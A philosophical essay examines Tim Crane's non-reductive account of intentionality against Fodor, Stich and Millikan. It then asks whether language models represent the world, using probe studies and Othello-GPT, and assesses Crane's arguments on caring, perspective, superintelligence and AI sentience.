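### Fodor's demand and the charge of mystery

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. His reason was that when physicists complete their list of the ultimate properties of things, it may include charge but will not include aboutness.

Crane can agree that aboutness is not basic in physics. He suggests that it may be basic in the theory of mind, which is compatible with its depending on physical facts. To get from dependence to reduction, Fodor needs the further premise that whatever depends on physical facts can also be defined in other terms. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, challenges the motivation for demanding a reduction by denying that science has discovered that intentional relations are questionable and causal ones are not. Frances Egan, whom she is criticising,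 would avoid the dispute by rejecting, in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, the presumption that theories of our cognitive capacities must describe them as representational.

A defender of Fodor may still find it unsatisfying to accept that aboutness depends on the brain without explaining how. Hurricanes are not on the physicists' list either, but meteorologists can explain how warm water and moving air produce them. We would similarly like to know why one pattern of firing is about cows and another is about nothing. Segal, in *Intentionality*, makes a similar objection to an early view of Franz Brentano's, arguing that it leaves intentionality mysterious because it does not say what makes the real Paris the object of a thought about Paris. Zarepour, in *On Crane’s Psychologistic Account of Intentionality*, makes a related criticism of Crane. Crane denies that intentionality is a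 relation to its objects, because people can think about things that do not exist. Zarepour argues that this has counterintuitive consequences for thoughts about things that do exist. For example, a farmer thinking about a cow in the barn does seem to be related to her.

In *The Mechanical Mind*, Crane argues that nothing of philosophical interest follows from mere puzzlement. He imagines someone who has learned about photosynthesis and cell growth and still finds it incredible that plants need only sun, water and soil. But biologists have explained how plants grow, whereas Fodor complains that nobody has explained aboutness. To answer Fodor, Crane needs the explanations of seeing, remembering and other capacities to leave nothing further to explain, and those explanations are still far from complete.

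## What this means for the claim that computers represent the world

Besides his causal theory, Fodor also drew hope from the computer. A computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, yet engineers can make its steps follow the pattern of a valid argument. Fodor proposed that thinking works the same way, by operating on sentences in the language of thought. Someone who believes that eggs are poisonous, and that the thing on the plate is an egg, leaves it alone because the two inner sentences share a symbol for eggs. On this view, the symbols have a *syntax*, the forms and rules by which they combine, and a *semantics*, what they stand for.

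In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed keeping syntax and dropping semantics, because he thought content was too vague and context-dependent for a science of the mind. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, replied that without semantics nobody could say what the syntax is.

A brain state has many physical properties, and some, such as its chemical properties, may have nothing to do with syntax. Fodor can pick out the syntactic properties as those through which beliefs and desires produce inferences and intentional actions. Stich cannot use that description, because it mentions content. He might instead look for the states that cause behaviour. But people greet a friend by waving, saying "hi" or punching him playfully on the arm, and these movements have little in common except the content of the states that cause them.

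Stich's other option is to ignore beliefs and desires and call a state syntactic if it fits into a regular system of causal rules. Crane objects with the example of Network South-East, then part of British Rail. Its engines and carriages combine into "well-formed" trains, and a timetable determines which train goes where. By Stich's standard, being the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street would be a syntactic property. But a railway has no syntax, so fitting into a regular causal system is not enough to make a state syntactic.

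Crane concludes only that if there is a language of thought, its sentences have meanings as well as syntax. He links this to Fodor's slogan "No computation without representation". If the slogan holds for computation in general, a process counts as a computation only if its states already represent something, so computation cannot be what makes them represent. Fodor can accept this, because he explained content by asymmetric dependence and used computation to explain how one thought leads to another. It is more of a problem for *computational functionalism*, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations. If we need to know what the states represent before we can say which computations occur, this view's explanation of representation is circular.

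A pocket calculator looks like a counterexample, because engineers can specify which voltages count as 0 and 1, and what the chip does with them, without deciding whether the digits stand for sheep or pounds. Crane allows that anyone can invent shapes and rules and call the rules syntax, but in such a system well-formedness is only stipulated. The calculator's makers stipulate its rules, whereas a brain has no makers. A functionalist could still say that biological functions determine which brain states count as the same symbol without giving them content, and the railway example doesn't rule this out.

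A large language model is a network of simple units that developers train to predict the next word of a text. As it processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Nobody stipulates what these inner states stand for, so anyone who thinks they represent the world needs a reason other than the designers' intentions.

### From tracking to representing

One common line of thought goes as follows:

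1. An inner state of the machine covaries with some feature of the world, or training shaped the state to track that feature.
2. A state that covaries with a feature, or has the function of tracking it, represents that feature.
3. So the machine represents that feature.

Experiments can test premise 1. Premise 2 is a philosophical theory, and Crane's doubts about Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all apply to it. If those doubts are sound, premise 2 lacks support and the argument gives no reason to accept its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

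*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) contains a suitable experiment. The researchers gave a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a record of interventions on an environment, followed by a question with two possible answers about either an intervention's direct target or the delay before its effect. They kept the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed throughout. They then used a linear decoder, often called a *probe*, to recover the right answer from the activations in the model's last layer. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results and picks an answer depending on whether the total passes a threshold.

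The decoder scored 0.958 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.847 when the researchers renamed the items in the record and to 0.583 when they shifted the delays. A separate memory, which the researchers designed to accept new information only on good evidence, scored 1.000 in all three conditions, so the task remained solvable after the changes.

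Even the first score raises the same problem for the simplest causal theory as the farmer's state K did. The activations covary better with *direct target, in a record with the usual delays* than with *direct target*, so the theory favours the narrower content, and the failures with new delays no longer count as the model's errors. Dretske's 1981 theory, which requires certainty, does not avoid this problem.

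Unlike in the farmer's case, the model may still have contained the answer for the new delays but encoded it differently, so the decoder failed. Even so, a covariation theory assigns content to a type of state that recurs, and patterns that differ for each set of delays would not be a single type.

The model is also connected to the world indirectly, through text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports probes for *above*, *below*, *left* and *right* in the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained and tested the probes on 10,000 sentences of the form "the watch is to the right of the radio", and accuracy was consistently high beyond the third layer. But the activations covaried with the wording of the sentences, whether or not any real objects stood in those positions.

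Asymmetric dependence makes this problem harder to solve. Suppose somebody falsifies the record in the Qwen experiment. The model receives the same words as it would from a true record of a different environment, so it goes into the same state. On Fodor's theory, this is an error only if the false record's power to produce the state depends on the real mechanism's power to produce it. Inside the model, the dependence seems to run the other way. The mechanism affects the activations only through the text, and with the weights fixed, the text would have the same effect even if there were no environment. Real delays and causes did influence the people who wrote the training data, but Fodor's third clause excludes dependence that lies only in the past.

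A defender of machine representation can point out that cows affect the farmer only through the retina too. Fodor could answer that no single retinal pattern matters, because cows cause K from many angles and distances. The Qwen results are mixed on whether the model is similarly flexible. The decoder still did fairly well after the renaming, which suggests that the state does not depend wholly on particular words, but it did only slightly better than guessing when the delays were shifted.

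### Training as a source of functions

Millikan's condition requires a history of selection and a mechanism that uses the state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training provides the history. At each step, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text slightly better, and arrangements of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as useful traits do. Unlike genetic mutations, these adjustments are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter to a teleological theory. Millikan's own view supports them, since she grants functions to habits that an animal learns by trial and error.

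However, gradient descent changes many weights together, so it could produce a state that never improved a prediction, just as evolution produced the heart's thump as a by-product of pumping. Before we could say that the state in Qwen has a function, we would have to show that the model uses it. A probe cannot show this by itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a model need not rely on a feature that a probe can decode, and that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels.

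*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a gap of this sort. The researchers paired questions about whether one thing causes another with their reversed versions. They compared a probe's reading of the model's activations with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run. The activations could encode the direction of causation even when the answers did not reflect it. If no other part of the model used that state, it would have no content on Millikan's theory, however well the probe performed.

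A state that the model uses may still have more than one candidate content. The first stage of training rewards predicting words, so when a text repeats a popular falsehood, the model does better by predicting the falsehood. The circumstance that explains a state's past successes might therefore be *texts like this one treat the effect as delayed* rather than *the effect is delayed*. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, as some understanding of physics would help with predicting a physics textbook. This is plausible where writers mostly get things right, and a later stage of training, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, may reward truth more directly. But both contents fit much of the state's history, just as *fly* and *frog food* both fit the frog's.

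### What Goldstein and Levinstein establish

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation taken from the literature, and their argument does not depend on any one theory. The conditions are that a representation should carry information, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from selection.

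Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers could determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that no legal game could produce. In another test, the researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those games.

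Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work from 2025 that traced the steps inside a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it composed a poem, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the line that would end in one. The same core features were active for a given concept in English, French and Chinese. These findings answer the worry that probes detect only by-products the model doesn't use, at least for these states. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favorable findings. Othello-GPT may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules, and models that do well on standard tests can have incoherent internal maps of a city.

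This is strong evidence for the first premise of the argument from tracking. The second premise still needs a defence, because a machine could meet five necessary conditions and lack a sixth. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of their conditions, though less fully than language models do. They set aside theories on which representation is primitive, because they find it hard to say whether an AI system could have primitive representational properties. Crane's non-reductive view is one of these theories, so he can accept nearly all their evidence without accepting the conclusion.

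Crane also cannot conclude from the non-reductive view that computers don't represent the world. If representation has no definition, nobody can show that a machine lacks it by pointing to an unmet condition. The kind of explanation Crane prefers might even support the claim that machines represent the world. Software agents based on language models now break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. Explaining this by what the agent believes and wants seems as natural as explaining that the farmer mistakes horses for cows in dim light. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise urges more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves leave it open whether language models have beliefs and desires, partly because users set an agent's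 goals and small changes in a prompt can greatly alter its behaviour. To deny that these systems have minds, Crane needs further premises, and he has offered several since 2020.

### Caring, perspective and intelligence

*Computers don't give a damn* (Crane, 2020) reviews Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith contrasts reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, with judgment, which requires a commitment to the world one is thinking about. The review's title echoes a complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland, and its subtitle calls genuine thinking machines improbable, not impossible. In the opening, which RealClearBooks (2020) reprinted, Crane concedes that many older arguments against AI failed. Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument that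 computers don't care about anything is safer, because it doesn't depend on their failing at any particular task.

But judgment may require caring even if representation does not, though a severely depressed person may care about almost nothing and still believe that it is raining. Smith's defenders could say that such a person still treats the belief as right or wrong depending on the weather, and that judgment requires only this minimal concern for getting things right. They would then have to explain why an agent that rewrites its code after a failed test lacks even that concern.

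Crane's next argument appears in an interview. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, states it in terms Crane accepts as clearer than his own. To have a mind, a thing must be an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single unified one. Hundreds of thousands of people may prompt the same language model at once, and if one person produced all the replies, we would suspect some breakdown. The model's architecture is therefore incompatible with a single perspective on the world, and so with having a mind.

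Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session with a model as a separate agent. The agent playing chess with you would have no interest in a poem another user has requested. If that is right, the number of users counts against a single shared mind, but not against many short-lived ones. Crane could reply that a session is not an organism, but his argument would then depend entirely on the requirement that minds belong to organisms, which needs its own support. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that philosophers' proposed views on consciousness and biology tend not to settle whether an AI system could be conscious. One thesis that would settle it is that biological states are necessary for consciousness, at least given the laws of nature. Every known mind belongs to an organism, but that does not establish such a law, and a parallel law about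 representation would need its own evidence.

In the same interview Crane calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People can think without thinking intelligently. Some people are poor at mathematics but have a sharp sense of how others feel, and Crane sees no single scale that ranks both abilities. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence. If he is right, a machine's high scores do not show that it shares an inner quality called intelligence with us.

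The conclusion about superintelligence goes too far. "Fit" is also an evaluative word, and no single scale ranks swimmers against weightlifters, but an athlete who beat everyone at every event would be fitter than the rest. Nick Bostrom, whom Crane mentions, defines superintelligence by performance well above the human level in nearly every domain of interest, which requires many comparisons but no common scale. One can also accept that "intelligent" is evaluative and still argue that a machine's success is best explained by its representing things, because that argument is about how the machine succeeds and doesn't need the word "intelligent".

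### Simulating a mind and building one

Crane (2026) replies to the philosopher Jonathan Birch in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*. The paper is about sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Its arguments do not automatically apply to representation, because a state might represent something without feeling like anything. Birch and Crane both doubt that today's language models are candidates for sentience. Birch gives three reasons for taking seriously the possibility that future AI will be sentient, and Crane disputes all of them.

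One of his complaints is that Birch does not adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated brain need not feel pain. But some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. For example, a program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures does add them up. The two sides disagree about whether representing is more like raining or more like adding, and until we know which it is, we can't use the distinction to draw conclusions about language models.

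Crane also says that appealing to computational functionalism in this debate begs the question. Someone who doubts that a computer could feel pain already doubts that the right computations are enough for feeling, so they will not accept the view as a premise. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats computational functionalism as established. It is weaker against an argument for precaution, which is Birch's concern, because that needs only a realistic chance that the view is true. Functionalists also have arguments that do not start from computers. For example, they ask at what point a person would stop feeling pain if surgeons replaced all their neurons, one at a time, with devices that did the same job.

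Crane also objects that Birch conflates the idea of an artificial mind with computational AI, which Crane calls "Real Existing AI". Doubts about computational AI need not extend to every artificial mind, since someone might build a mind by copying whatever in the brain makes thought possible. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness, but likewise leaves room for artificial consciousness, which it considers more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Some machines will be hard to classify. A neuromorphic chip, for example, is a computer, but it also copies part of what a brain physically does, because its circuits imitate the electrical behaviour of neurons.
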